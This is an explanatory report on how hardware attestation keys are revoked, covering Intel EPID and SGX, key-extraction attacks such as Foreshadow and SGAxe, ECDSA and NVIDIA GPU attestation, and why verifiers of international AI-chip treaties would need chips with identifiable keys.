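A film service had to contact Intel twice to get an attestation, according to Intel's specification of its attestation service. The customer's machine first identified its group to the film service, which fetched that group's signature revocation list from Intel and sent it to the machine. The machine's quoting enclave then signed a quote, with a non-revocation proof for every entry on the list. The film service sent the quote to Intel, which checked it and returned a signed report with the result.

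Each group had its own signature list, so a machine never had to give proofs about signatures from other groups. Intel's part in the exchange also kept verifiers from relying on old lists. If the film service reused a list after Intel had published a newer one, the report came back with a version error and the service had to ask the machine for a fresh quote. Intel kept the group list and the private-key list and applied them itself.

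### Four lists

Intel also published EPID software for other companies to use. In its documentation, Intel describes four lists:

| List | Who keeps it | What an entry contains | What an entry blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | issuer | a group | every device in the group |
| Private key | issuer | an exposed private key | one device |
| Signature | issuer | part of a suspect signature | the device that made it |
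| Verifier blacklist | one verifier | a signature under an agreed basename | the device that made it, at that verifier only |

The verifier first checks the signature against the group public key, because the lists only matter if a group member made the signature. It then checks the lists in the order of the table, stopping if the issuer has revoked the group and skipping the third list if the private key is on the second. This order also puts the tests that need less computation first.

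A verifier uses the verifier blacklist when it distrusts a device but lacks the evidence to ask the issuer for a revocation. The verifier only compares tags, so devices give no proofs about the entries. DAA also allows this kind of local blocking.

Each entry on the signature list slows down signing for the whole group, so Intel has the issuer keep the list short. When somebody reports a fraudulent signature, the issuer checks whether a key on the private-key list made it and, if so, leaves it off the signature list. When somebody reports an exposed key, the issuer removes any signatures made with that key from the signature list.

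Suppose the signature list contains (4, 8), (3, 2) and (4, 12), and the secret 7 is then posted online. The issuer computes 4⁷ = 8 and 3⁷ = 2 modulo 23, which match the first two tags. The third tag is 12 instead of 8, so it came from another key. The issuer adds 7 to the private-key list and deletes the first two pairs, so every honest device now gives one proof instead of three.

Moving entries like this is safe only if verifiers update both lists together. A verifier with the new signature list and an old private-key list would accept the thief again, because he would be on neither. Intel tells verifiers to check each list's version number to make sure they have the newest.

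Revoking a group cancels all its keys at once, and in SGX a group contained millions of processors. Intel wrote that group revocation "is expected to be a rare event".

### Out of date but not revoked

A flaw that lets software read attestation keys puts every machine with that flaw at risk, although attackers may have taken only a few keys. The private-key and signature lists can't deal with this, because nobody knows which keys to list. Revoking the whole group would stop the thieves but also lock out millions of honest owners. For SGX, Intel used a milder measure, which appears in the last row of this table of possible results:

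| Result | What Intel found | Intel's advice to the service |
|---|---|---|
| OK | a valid signature from an up-to-date machine | none needed |
| KEY_REVOKED | a key on the private-key list | do not trust the quote |
| SIGNATURE_REVOKED | a key behind a listed signature | do not trust the quote |
| GROUP_REVOKED | a group on the group list | do not trust the quote |
| GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE | a valid signature from a machine that lacks security updates | decide for yourself |

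In the last case, according to Intel's specification, the machine "has not been identified as compromised and thus it is not revoked."

This result depends on tying each key to a security version. Much of a processor's behaviour comes from microcode, low-level firmware that Intel can replace, usually through an update from the computer's manufacturer. When Intel fixes a security flaw in the microcode, it raises the security version number. The processor then derives a new provisioning key from a root key in the hardware, Anati explains, and has to register a new EPID key with Intel's server. Intel calls this process a recovery of the trusted computing base, the components on which SGX's security depends.

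A thief can't use stolen keys to join the new group, because joining requires the new provisioning key. The processor derives that key with a one-way function, so he can't calculate it from the old one. He can install the update on his own machine and join the new group legitimately, but the update should then stop him from extracting the new key.

Intel followed the same pattern outside SGX. The management engine is a subsystem of Intel computers with its own firmware. When an update raises the firmware's security version, the machine moves to another EPID group and needs a new key. According to Intel's developer guide, software on the machine handles this automatically.

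An SGX owner who does not update keeps a working key in the old group. Each service decides whether to accept keys from that group, and a service that does can't distinguish the group's honest members from a thief who has extracted one of their keys.

After an update, Intel also waited before it stopped counting unpatched machines as up to date. Intel explains that an immediate change could deny service to a large share of a company's users. A later version of the attestation service let companies ask for the new standard early.

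### Foreshadow

The first published theft of an SGX attestation key came in 2018. *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) describes a flaw that let software read the memory of any enclave, including Intel's own. Two teams had found the flaw independently and reported it to Intel that January. Intel confirmed that it affected all its Core processors with SGX.

The quoting enclave stores the attestation key on disk, encrypted with a sealing key that other programs should be unable to obtain. In *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019) report that they extracted the sealing key and used it to decrypt the attestation key. They could then sign quotes for programs that were not running in an enclave, and Intel's attestation service approved those quotes. They add that any number of fake machines could use one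 leaked key until Intel revoked it.

Fixing Foreshadow required a microcode update, and under Intel's rules the machines that installed it had to obtain new EPID keys. Intel also seems to have revoked some individual keys. *CacheOut* (van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, 2020) states that Intel had "long since" revoked the attestation keys extracted with Foreshadow. Intel's specification doesn't confirm this, because it describes the revocation lists without recording which keys were on them.

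Intel can't have revoked every key that Foreshadow put at risk, because another team later used the same attack on an unpatched machine and extracted a key that still worked. Intel most likely revoked the few keys it knew about and treated the remaining unpatched machines as out of date.

### SGAxe and the bot

In 2020, van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin extracted an attestation key from a machine with all available updates (*SGAxe*). This was worse for services than an attack on an old machine, because Intel considered the updated machine trustworthy and its quotes passed even the strictest check. After Foreshadow, a cautious service could refuse every out-of-date group.

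The researchers had told Intel about the underlying flaw in October 2019, and Intel planned to release the microcode update on 9 June 2020. For about eight months, anyone else who discovered the attack could have used it against fully updated machines.

To show what a stolen key could do, the researchers set up a Twitter bot. According to *CacheOut*, anyone could pass attestation without owning an SGX machine by sending the bot a quote, which it would sign with one of the extracted keys.

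EPID's signature list is well suited to stopping such a bot, because Intel could have requested a signature from it and added that signature to the list. The researchers expected their quotes to pass only until Intel revoked the key.

Listing the bot's key would not have affected keys that other people might have extracted. For those, *CacheOut* describes the same remedy as before, a microcode update followed by a recovery, which it says would invalidate all earlier attestation keys. But if Intel handled the recovery as its specification describes, the old keys would still produce valid signatures. These would get the result GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE, so the keys would be useless only at services that refused this result.

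### Why Intel preferred linkable signatures

A company signing up for the attestation service had to choose between signatures on random bases and linkable signatures under a basename. Intel recommends the second on its sign-up page: "Name Base Mode is preferred to protect against compromise."

With random bases, van Schaik and colleagues point out, one private key is enough to forge signatures for a whole group of millions of processors. If the film service used a basename instead, everyone who used the bot there would show the same tag, and the service could block that tag at once, without waiting for Intel to update a list.

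Intel made such repeats easy to spot. For linkable signatures, its report included a pseudonym consisting of the signature's base B and tag K, each 64 bytes long.

Researchers' warnings that one stolen key undermines trust in all of SGX therefore apply mainly to services that use random bases. Van Schaik and colleagues say this themselves, and note that Intel did not recommend this unlinkable mode by default.

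Linkable signatures don't help against a thief who uses his key sparingly, since he looks like one ordinary customer. A block also applies only to the key in use at the time. A microcode update gives the processor a new secret and a new tag, so the film service can no longer recognise it. A blacklisted device would then no longer be blocked, although its owner would have to extract the new key before he could share a key again.

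Intel's advice to use basenames with SGX also shows how much privacy SGX gave up in practice, because basenames were the part of DAA that privacy advocates had disliked.

### A film player that accepted old machines

CyberLink's PowerDVD resembles the film service in Brickell and Li's example. It plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC and uses SGX to hide the discs' decryption keys from the PC's owner. The program attests to a server, which then sends it the keys.

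*How Stuff Gets eXposed* reports that PowerDVD worked on machines without current security updates. The researchers extracted the attestation keys from an unpatched PC whose processor was vulnerable to Foreshadow. They then ran CyberLink's code outside SGX and used the keys to sign their own attestations. The server couldn't distinguish this imitation from a real enclave and sent it the decryption keys, which would let anyone play the discs without SGX.

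The update for Foreshadow could not prevent this, because the attacker owned the machine and chose not to install it. CyberLink could have prevented it by refusing to serve out-of-date groups, but it had a commercial reason to accept them. Few PCs supported SGX, and CyberLink's customers would have had to install a BIOS update, which replaces the computer's basic firmware, just to watch a film. The researchers thought PowerDVD would probably keep trusting out-of-date machines.

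Many owners could not have updated promptly. For six common SGX vulnerabilities, the study found that computer makers took almost two months to release a fix after the flaw became public. Some products received a fix before disclosure, others received one several months after, and some may never have received one.

The same study describes an attack that did not require a forged attestation. Secret Network is a blockchain with encrypted transactions, and every participating enclave holds the same master key. The researchers bought a PC with a publicly known flaw, registered it in the normal way and extracted the master key. The PC was a genuine Intel machine running the right program, so a list of stolen attestation keys would not have stopped the attack.

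The flaw had become public on 9 August 2022. Intel had planned the recovery for 7 March 2023, then moved it forward to 29 November 2022, although recovery for popular servers and desktops would not come until January. The network's developers could not wait that long, so on 4 October they cancelled their own access to Intel's attestation service, which blocked all new machines, including those without the flaw. By 2 November, they were admitting processor types that did not have the flaw.

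These measures could not protect past transactions. The master key could decrypt every transaction since the chain began, and an attacker who had registered a vulnerable machine before October could extract the key from it at any later time. Revoking an attestation key has the same limit, because it stops a service from sending more secrets but can't take back those already sent.

### The root-key claim of 2024

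In 2024, Mark Ermolov of the Russian security company Positive Technologies announced that he had read the root provisioning key from an Intel processor. He said a second root key, used for sealing, was also compromised. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, Intel replied that the processor was a cheap Celeron model discontinued several years earlier. Ermolov also had physical access to the machine and exploited several flaws for which Intel had offered fixes since 2017. Intel concluded that the attack did not matter for current servers, and heise online found its arguments understandable.

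A root key is more useful to a thief than an attestation key. The processor derives its provisioning key for each security version from a root key, so a thief who has the root key and knows the derivation could, in principle, calculate the provisioning keys for later versions. The thief could then join each new group without installing any update, so the usual recovery would not shut them out.

Intel could still refuse to issue this one processor a new key. According to heise online, older documentation states that every processor has its own root provisioning key and that Intel keeps a copy in a protected data centre. Intel could therefore identify the processor a published root key came from, and the leak would not expose the root keys of other processors. The heise article mentions no revocation of either a single key or a group.

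Intel's reply is convincing for a company that rents servers and has no reason to accept a Celeron. The point about fixes is weaker when the computer's owner is the potential attacker, as with PowerDVD, because the owner can choose not to install the fixes. A service open to all SGX computers would have to decide whether it still trusted the old Celeron's group.

### Did extraction stay rare?

Brickell and Li expected revocation lists to stay short because an attacker would have to break open each chip separately. Few extractions have been published, and researchers carried them out. *CacheOut* reports no known criminal use of either of its attacks. This is weak evidence that thefts were rare, since Foreshadow and SGAxe leave no traces in ordinary logs and a thief has good reason to keep quiet.

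Ermolov's attack, which used physical access to an old chip, fits Brickell and Li's assumption, but Foreshadow and SGAxe do not. Neither of those two attacks required damaging a chip. Once somebody had written the software, extracting each further key took little more than access to another vulnerable PC, which an attacker could get by buying one.

Extractions may have been rare, but Intel could not rely on this. It had to treat every unpatched machine as a possible source of stolen keys, and lists for revoking individual keys were of little use for that. Replacing all the keys became the normal response to a serious flaw in SGX, although Jeudy and Sanders consider this kind of step too cumbersome for routine use. The replacement protected a service only once it began refusing the old groups, and CyberLink was still accepting them years after Foreshadow.

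## What replaced anonymous attestation in data centres, and how are keys revoked there?

In data centres, ordinary certificates have replaced anonymous signatures. Each current Intel server and NVIDIA data-centre GPU has its own certified key, which identifies the machine whenever it attests. The manufacturer can revoke that key by listing the certificate's serial number, so verifiers can check for revocation with a simple lookup, which DAA and EPID rule out. The lookup was of little use in 2025, when researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated servers. Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks.

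### The end of Intel's EPID service

Intel shut down its EPID attestation service on 2 April 2025, a date it had announced in advance. It had restricted the service's development version since 29 September 2024. An old SGX processor may still hold a working EPID key, but only Intel's service could check its quotes, because the quoting enclave encrypts each signature for that service.

Intel then removed the functions for EPID attestation from version 2.28 of its SGX development kit for Linux, dated 5 March 2026, according to its release notes (Intel, 2026). Version 2.28 of the software that runs on SGX machines also drops the EPID library itself.

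Intel had dropped EPID from its larger server chips earlier. The third generation of Xeon Scalable, its main server line, supports only ECDSA attestation, while some smaller Xeon E processors could use either method. ECDSA, the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm, is an ordinary signature scheme in which each private key has its own public key. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* lists ECDSA attestation as the only kind of remote attestation SGX now supports.

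Intel gave a commercial reason for closing the service. Many products that used EPID had passed the end of their servicing life, and Intel chose to concentrate on newer ones, which supported only ECDSA. This does not explain why Intel left EPID out of the newer chips.

The most likely explanation is that SGX's customers changed. Intel described the EPID service as meant for "privacy focused" uses on PCs and workstations. It recommends ECDSA to data centres that want to make attestation decisions themselves, and one of the uses it lists is to "prevent platform anonymity where it is not permitted". A company gains nothing from anonymity among its own servers, and it usually wants to know which one is attesting.

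Stolen keys are a less likely explanation. Intel had already released ECDSA attestation software and planned a further update for March 2020, three months before the SGAxe attack became public. Foreshadow came early enough to have influenced the decision, but Intel does not mention it among its reasons.

### How an Intel server attests

The new scheme works as follows:

1. The processor derives a key pair from secrets in its hardware and its current patch level. Intel certifies the public half.
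2. The quoting enclave generates an ECDSA key pair for attestation, and the processor's certified key signs the new public key.
3. The quoting enclave signs quotes with the new private key.
4. The verifier follows the signatures from the quote back to Intel's root certificate and checks that none of the certificates is on a revocation list.
5. The verifier compares the server's patch level with data that Intel publishes for that type of processor.

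The processors in a multi-processor server share their root keys, so the whole server has a single identity. Intel issues a separate certificate for each patch level, so an update gives the server a new certificate. Both certificates contain the same platform identifier, so a verifier can still recognise the server after the update. Under EPID, a verifier lost track of a processor after an update.

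With such certificates, the film service and the bank could match their records, but they could also warn each other about a stolen key.

The change also reduced what Intel sees. A verifier no longer has to send every quote to Intel, because it can download Intel's certificates and lists and check quotes on its own computers. Intel also offers to check quotes for customers who prefer that.

### Serial numbers and patch levels

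Intel revokes a server's key by adding the serial number of the key's certificate to a certificate revocation list, a signed file in a standard format. Unlike a device under EPID, the server doesn't have to prove anything about the list.

Each entry takes roughly 40 bytes, so a list of 100,000 certificates is about 4 megabytes, which a verifier can download once and use for every server.

In version 1.24 of its ECDSA software, Intel enlarged the enclave that verifies quotes so that it could hold a long revocation list. The release notes don't give the list's length or the reason it grew. One machine can account for several entries, because Intel has to revoke the machine's certificates for all patch levels to exclude it completely.

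When an update can fix a flaw, Intel still relies on patch levels. It publishes which levels are current for each type of processor, and a verifier can refuse servers below whatever level it chooses. Like the out-of-date result under EPID, this does not protect a service that accepts unpatched machines, as PowerDVD did.

One disadvantage of certificate lists is that each verifier has to fetch the new list, and a verifier that keeps using an old copy will continue to accept an exposed private key. Intel's old service checked every quote against its EPID lists, so revoking a key took effect for all verifiers at once.

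### How an NVIDIA GPU attests

NVIDIA introduced a similar scheme with the H100, a data-centre GPU that many companies use to train and run AI models. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how it works.

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key, called the identity key, into each GPU's fuses. It keeps the public half and destroys all other copies of the private half. The GPU therefore never has to enrol over the internet, which an SGX processor had to do to get its EPID key. Whenever the whole chip resets, the GPU generates an attestation key and uses the identity key to sign a certificate for it.

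To attest the GPU, a verifier sends a fresh random number of at least 128 bits. The GPU measures its firmware and configuration and signs the result, along with the random number, using the attestation key. The verifier then makes three checks:

- It follows the certificates from the attestation key to the identity key, through one or more intermediate certificates, to NVIDIA's root.
- It asks whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in this chain.
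- It compares the measurements with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that GPU model and driver version.

The attestation key gives the GPU no anonymity, because the key's certificate always leads back to the same identity key. NVIDIA's check also returns a unique device identifier to the verifier.

To check whether a GPU's certificate has been revoked, a verifier sends the certificate's serial number to NVIDIA's online service, which returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". In the example in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the reply is valid for one day, so a verifier that reuses replies until they expire could accept a revoked GPU for up to a day.

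NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, a revocation that the issuer can reverse. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the verifier then gets a warning. This could be useful when somebody suspects a theft but hasn't proved it. Under EPID, a verifier in this position could use only its own local blacklist.

NVIDIA could also revoke an intermediate certificate in the chain, and verifiers would then reject every GPU certified under it, much as they rejected every processor in a revoked EPID group. The reference values for drivers and firmware have their own certificates, so NVIDIA can withdraw a flawed version without revoking any GPU.

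An SGX processor could get a new EPID key after an update, but a GPU can't get a new identity key, because nobody can rewrite its fuses. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises the owner of a GPU with a revoked certificate to stop using the GPU and get a replacement. If a flaw exposed the identity keys of a whole generation of GPUs, NVIDIA would have to choose between trusting keys that thieves might hold and revoking them, which would make its customers' GPUs useless for attestation.

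### What NVIDIA learns

NVIDIA recommends that verifiers send the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service, which does all the checks and returns a signed result. According to its privacy notice, NVIDIA collects IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify the GPU. NVIDIA therefore knows who is asking about which GPU, which is more than Intel learned through EPID.

A verifier can check GPU evidence itself but still depends on NVIDIA for the data it needs to do so. Intel's verification service, for instance, can examine the evidence without sending it to NVIDIA, but gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. In 2025 NVIDIA announced that users would need an API key starting 15 August, which would tie each query to an account.

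NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product for sites that have no internet connection or must keep their data local. The product stores reference values and certificate statuses on the customer's premises, which hides individual queries from NVIDIA. The local verifier then relies on stored statuses, and Nertney warns that it may miss a revocation if the data is out of date.

### Three physical attacks in 2025

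The servers described so far use secret keys that software should be unable to read. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on them, all of which require physical access to the server's memory:

| Attack | Intel processors affected | Cost of equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | third-generation Xeon Scalable | under $50 | tampering with protected data |
| WireTap | third-generation Xeon Scalable | about $1,000 | reading protected data, including attestation keys |
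| TEE.fail | fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable, Xeon 6 | under $1,000 | attestation keys from fully updated machines |

In *TEE.fail*, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue extended their WireTap attack to servers with a newer type of memory. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), they report extracting keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Both systems protect entire virtual machines, which are simulated computers that let several customers share one server. Some of the attestation keys came from fully updated machines that counted as trusted.

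The researchers also used stolen processor keys to defeat NVIDIA's protection for AI workloads. They could run a workload with no protection while the customer's checks still passed. They didn't need a GPU's identity key, because the GPU's protection works only together with a protected virtual machine on the processor, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains. The customer relies on that virtual machine to check the GPU and control the data sent to it, so a genuine GPU doesn't protect the workload if the processor's attestation is false.

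NVIDIA's status check can't catch this. It would correctly report the GPU's certificate as good, because nobody has stolen the GPU's key. The certificate that needs revoking belongs to the processor, so a customer has to check the revocation lists of two manufacturers, and a delay by either can leave the customer exposed.

### Out of scope

Intel and AMD both declined to treat the attacks as flaws in their products. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (28 October 2025) repeats its position on WireTap and Battering RAM, that such physical attacks are out of scope. On the same day, AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. Neither company announced that it had revoked a key.

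Whether this position is reasonable depends on who owns the server. Someone who rents a server from a large cloud company may be content with that company's guards and locks, since an attacker would need to get an accomplice into the building. But Nertney describes the technology's purpose as protecting customers' data from the owners and operators of the machines. Those people can open the server whenever they like.

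Blockchain networks are the most exposed, because strangers run their servers and may earn money by cheating. The Hacker News (2025) names Phala Network, Secret Network, Crust Network and IntegriTEE as networks that WireTap could affect. An attacker could read confidential transactions or collect rewards for work that their server hadn't done properly. After the earlier theft of its master key, Secret Network could respond by admitting only processors without the flaw, but a physical attack on current servers leaves it with fewer types to admit.

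### Did identifiable keys make revocation faster?

Revoking a stolen key requires somebody to notice the fraud, the issuer to decide to revoke, and verifiers to learn of the decision. Identifiable keys mainly help with the decision, because the issuer can tell from a single fraudulent attestation which certificate to revoke.

Intel can also use its own records to revoke a server's certificates when an investigator finds that someone has tampered with the server, even if nobody has a fraudulent attestation from it.

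Noticing the fraud is still the hard part, because a thief who uses a stolen key sparingly looks like an honest owner. The third step may take longer than under EPID, since verifiers keep their own copies of the lists. No published case gives the dates on which a server key was extracted, reported and revoked, so nobody can measure whether the whole process became faster.

The 2025 attacks raise a harder problem because they work on entire product lines. Suppose the film service catches one forged attestation and Intel revokes the server behind it. The thief can buy another server of the same model, which comes with a valid certificate, and use the same equipment again. Revocation then costs him the price of a server, which may be enough to stop someone who wants free films, but not someone with much more to gain.

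Updating does not help, because the researchers extracted keys from up-to-date machines and neither Intel nor AMD offered a patch that would stop them, so a cautious verifier has no higher patch level to demand. Intel could revoke every server in the affected generations, but this would punish all honest owners for an attack that few people may have carried out.

Because a verifier can recognise each server, which anonymity would prevent, it can keep a list of approved machines in buildings it trusts and refuse all others. It would then reject a key stolen from a server in someone's garage, even if nobody had reported the theft. The verifier has to establish where good machines are instead of finding bad keys, and an attestation doesn't include a machine's location. The verifier also has to trust whoever guards the building, since a thief with access to an approved server could still take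 its key.

### Where DAA and EPID remain

Some uses of EPID continued after Intel ended its service, because companies that run their own groups with Intel's published software can verify signatures without Intel. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, also included EPID in version 1.1 of FIDO Device Onboard (2022), a standard for connecting new industrial devices to their owners' networks. However, its inclusion doesn't show how many devices use EPID.

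DAA is still part of TPM 2.0, but a TPM can attest without it. The TPMs in NVIDIA's switch trays, which contain the network switches that connect its GPUs, use an ordinary key instead of DAA. NVIDIA installs and certifies this key before delivering the tray, so the TPM identifies itself just as the GPUs do.

Standards for logging in to websites have moved away from DAA. The first version of Web Authentication, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2019, let a security key or phone attest with an elliptic-curve form of DAA. The second version, from 2021, dropped this method. Instead, it describes a certification authority that issues a new certificate for each login credential, which is close to the privacy certification authority that DAA was meant to replace.

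The standard also allows manufacturers to put one attestation key into a large batch of devices. FIDO's rules for one of its protocols require at least 100,000 devices to share a key, so that the key doesn't identify anyone. If a thief extracts the key, the manufacturer has to revoke the whole batch. This can be tolerable for a security key, because each website account has its own login key and a user may be able to keep logging in after the attestation key is revoked.

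Work on DAA continues at the Internet Engineering Task Force, where Birkholz, Newton and colleagues proposed in 2025 to fit it into its general architecture for attestation. This would give designers a common way to describe anonymous attestation, but the makers of the main data-centre chips have already built their systems around keys that identify each machine.

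## Why would a treaty verifier want to know which AI chip signed?

A treaty verifier has to account for every AI chip a state has declared. It needs to notice when one stops reporting and then locate it. An anonymous signature proves that some genuine chip sent a report, but it doesn't show which chips didn't report, or whether one stolen key signed for several chips. The film service didn't have this problem because it only had to check devices that requested films.

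No treaty of this kind exists yet. Researchers have described how one could work, and the United States is close to passing a law on exported chips that would use some of the same methods.

### A register with a number for every chip

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to check rules on the training of large AI models. Training such a model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so a verifier can monitor the chips and their owners:

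1. An international body watches the factories that make advanced chips and follows each chip through packaging and sale. If a chip disappears on the way, the last holder has to answer for it.
2. When the chip reaches its final owner, the body enters the chip's unique number and the owner's name in a register. The owner must report when it resells or damages a chip.
3. At random moments, the chip's firmware records a hash of the part of the AI model that is in its memory. The chip either stores this hash or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
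4. The owner keeps a record of each training run. The verifier uses it to check that the run behind a recorded hash followed the rules.
5. The verifier picks chips from the register at random and inspects them.

At an inspection, the verifier first compares the serial number burned into the chip with the one it asked for. A match shows that the owner has produced the right chip and hasn't secretly sold it. The verifier then reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. An owner who doesn't want inspectors in its data centre can send the chip to a neutral site instead.

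The design therefore gives each chip a unique identity from the factory onwards, and Shavit's priorities for chip designers include a burned-in number that nobody can change. He considers the first step feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Chips sold before the register began are a gap in the scheme. Hundreds of thousands were already in use when Shavit wrote, many lacked the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find them.

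### How many chips to inspect

Suppose that a forbidden training run uses a share q of the owner's chips, and that a chip in the run holds evidence of it with probability r. One random inspection then exposes the run with probability q × r, and s inspections all miss it with probability (1 − qr)ˢ. To catch the run with probability p, the verifier needs

s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − qr).

Shavit's formula has this form, with an adjustment for runs that last longer than one round of inspections. In one of his examples, an owner has 100,000 chips and uses about 4,030 of them for a year, so q is 4%. Each chip records a hash every ten days on average, so about 95% of the chips in the run hold at least one hash from the past 30 days. Sixty inspections a year then give a 90% chance of catching the run. If the owner needs only 314 chips, the same chance requires 771 inspections a year.

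Shavit estimates that in a world with ten million chips, catching any run of about 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

These numbers apply only if the verifier chooses the chips. If it could ask only for "sixty chips", the owner would show it sixty that had taken no part in the run. The verifier must be able to name a chip in advance and recognise it on arrival, so the sampling requires some kind of number on each chip.

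### Proposals that could work either way

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines six layers of verification, some on the chips, some elsewhere in the data centre and some that rely on people. Its mechanisms include certificates in which hardware attests to a workload, taps on network cables, analog sensors for estimating how much computing takes place, and whistleblower programmes. The workload certificates are similar to the attestations that DAA and EPID produce, and a chip could sign them with either an identifiable or an anonymous key. A network tap or power sensor can measure a whole rack or building, so it is useful even to a verifier that doesn't know which chip signed what.

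*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a limit on pre-training computation as a stand-in for safety rules that are harder to define. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training. To check such a limit, a verifier has to add up the work of many chips, and if the chips report anonymously, it is hard to tell whether any were left out or counted twice.

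Another approach is to have the chip enforce the rules itself. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a security system that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned them to study. A guarantee processor beside each AI chip would check its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. The companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), also discusses encrypted clusters, whose chips need keys to recognise approved partners. That need alone doesn't determine whether an inspector can tell the chips apart. The inspector might rarely have to while the enclosures held, but would want to know which chip was affected if an owner broke one open.

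Much of this hardware still has to be developed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists verification hardware that is both tamper-proof and privacy-preserving as a task for future research.

### Tracking exported chips

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop the smuggling of American AI chips to China. The Senate bill, as introduced, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. A House committee approved its version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to the bill tracker The Lobby.

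The later *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) is more flexible. It would accept regular audits at the customer's site, written assurances from a trusted company that it still controls the chips, or location checks over the network. (The amendment calls the written assurances "attestations", although no chip signs them.) The Secretary of Commerce could keep a record of each product's location and current user. This would require telling the products apart, though the amendment doesn't prescribe a serial number or a key. It also gives the Secretary no mandate to demand kill switches or hardware changes for location checks.

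The amendment exempts chips inside the United States, so it would give other countries no way to check American data centres, whereas a treaty would have to cover both sides.

In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. As Eastland describes it, exported AI chips would need either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

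In March 2026 the chip industry's American trade association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, said NVIDIA representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. NVIDIA did not confirm this.

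On 30 November 2026, however, NVIDIA announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to install its Fleet Intelligence software. TechRadar reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and lets NVIDIA verify their identity and location during American export inspections. It confirms identity with NVIDIA's existing GPU attestation. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), this attestation works on the two newest GPU generations, while the older Hopper generation supplies only operating data. An owner who controls the server could presumably falsify such data more easily than a signature.

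### What a location check measures

According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Fleet Intelligence judges location partly by how long messages take. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a server at a known place sends a fresh random number and receives a signed answer within one millisecond, whoever signed is at most 100 kilometres away. The owner can delay an answer to seem further away, but can't make it arrive faster than the signal can travel.

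*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test with 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices. The probes placed a GPU server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. This is precise enough to detect most smuggling between distant countries, but a state could move chips to an undeclared building across town without changing the result.

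The method also locates the key rather than the chip. If the owner has extracted a chip's key, an ordinary computer in the declared data centre can answer on time in place of a chip on another continent.

### The owner as attacker

In consumer attestation, a film pirate usually breaks into his own machine, but he is one customer among millions. Most of the others are honest, and anonymity protects them. Under a treaty, a single owner may hold all the chips the verifier is checking, and that owner gains the most from a false report.

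A state can open its own servers and have a government laboratory attack the chips for as long as it likes. Intel and AMD treat such attacks as out of scope, but a treaty verifier can't, because the servers belong to the party it distrusts.

Shavit expects a determined owner with unlimited physical access to defeat a chip's attestation, so he adds inspections. He treats the owner as a "covert adversary", which will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. The verifier therefore only has to make the risk of discovery high enough to deter cheating.

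The owner may also have influence over the manufacturer. Shavit mentions that a chipmaker might help a state by writing firmware with a hidden way to switch off the recording. An intact chip could then sign a false report with its proper key, and neither an anonymous nor an identifiable signature would reveal that the report was false.

### Ten thousand chips, two hundred missing

In an example invented for this report, a state declares 10,000 chips, each of which must sign a weekly report on its own usage. The state secretly moves 200 of them to another building for a forbidden training run. Honest reports from these chips would reveal the run, so the state cuts them off from the verifier. It extracts the key from one of them, loads it onto an ordinary computer, and uses it to sign 200 reports of harmless work. The other 9,800 chips send truthful reports.

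| What the verifier can see | Full anonymity | Per-device identity |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Different chips reporting | can't tell | 9,801 |
| Chips reporting more than once | can't tell | one, 200 times |
| Declared chips that sent nothing | can't tell | 199 |

If every signature uses a fresh random base, the verifier receives 10,000 valid reports for 10,000 declared chips and has no reason to suspect fraud. The same stolen key could also sign the reports for 2,000 missing chips without being noticed.

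With a certificate for each chip, the verifier notices the fraud in the first week. An intact chip signs one report, so 200 reports from one chip mean that somebody has copied its key or tampered with it. (A basename that changes every week would also reveal the repetition, without naming the chip.)

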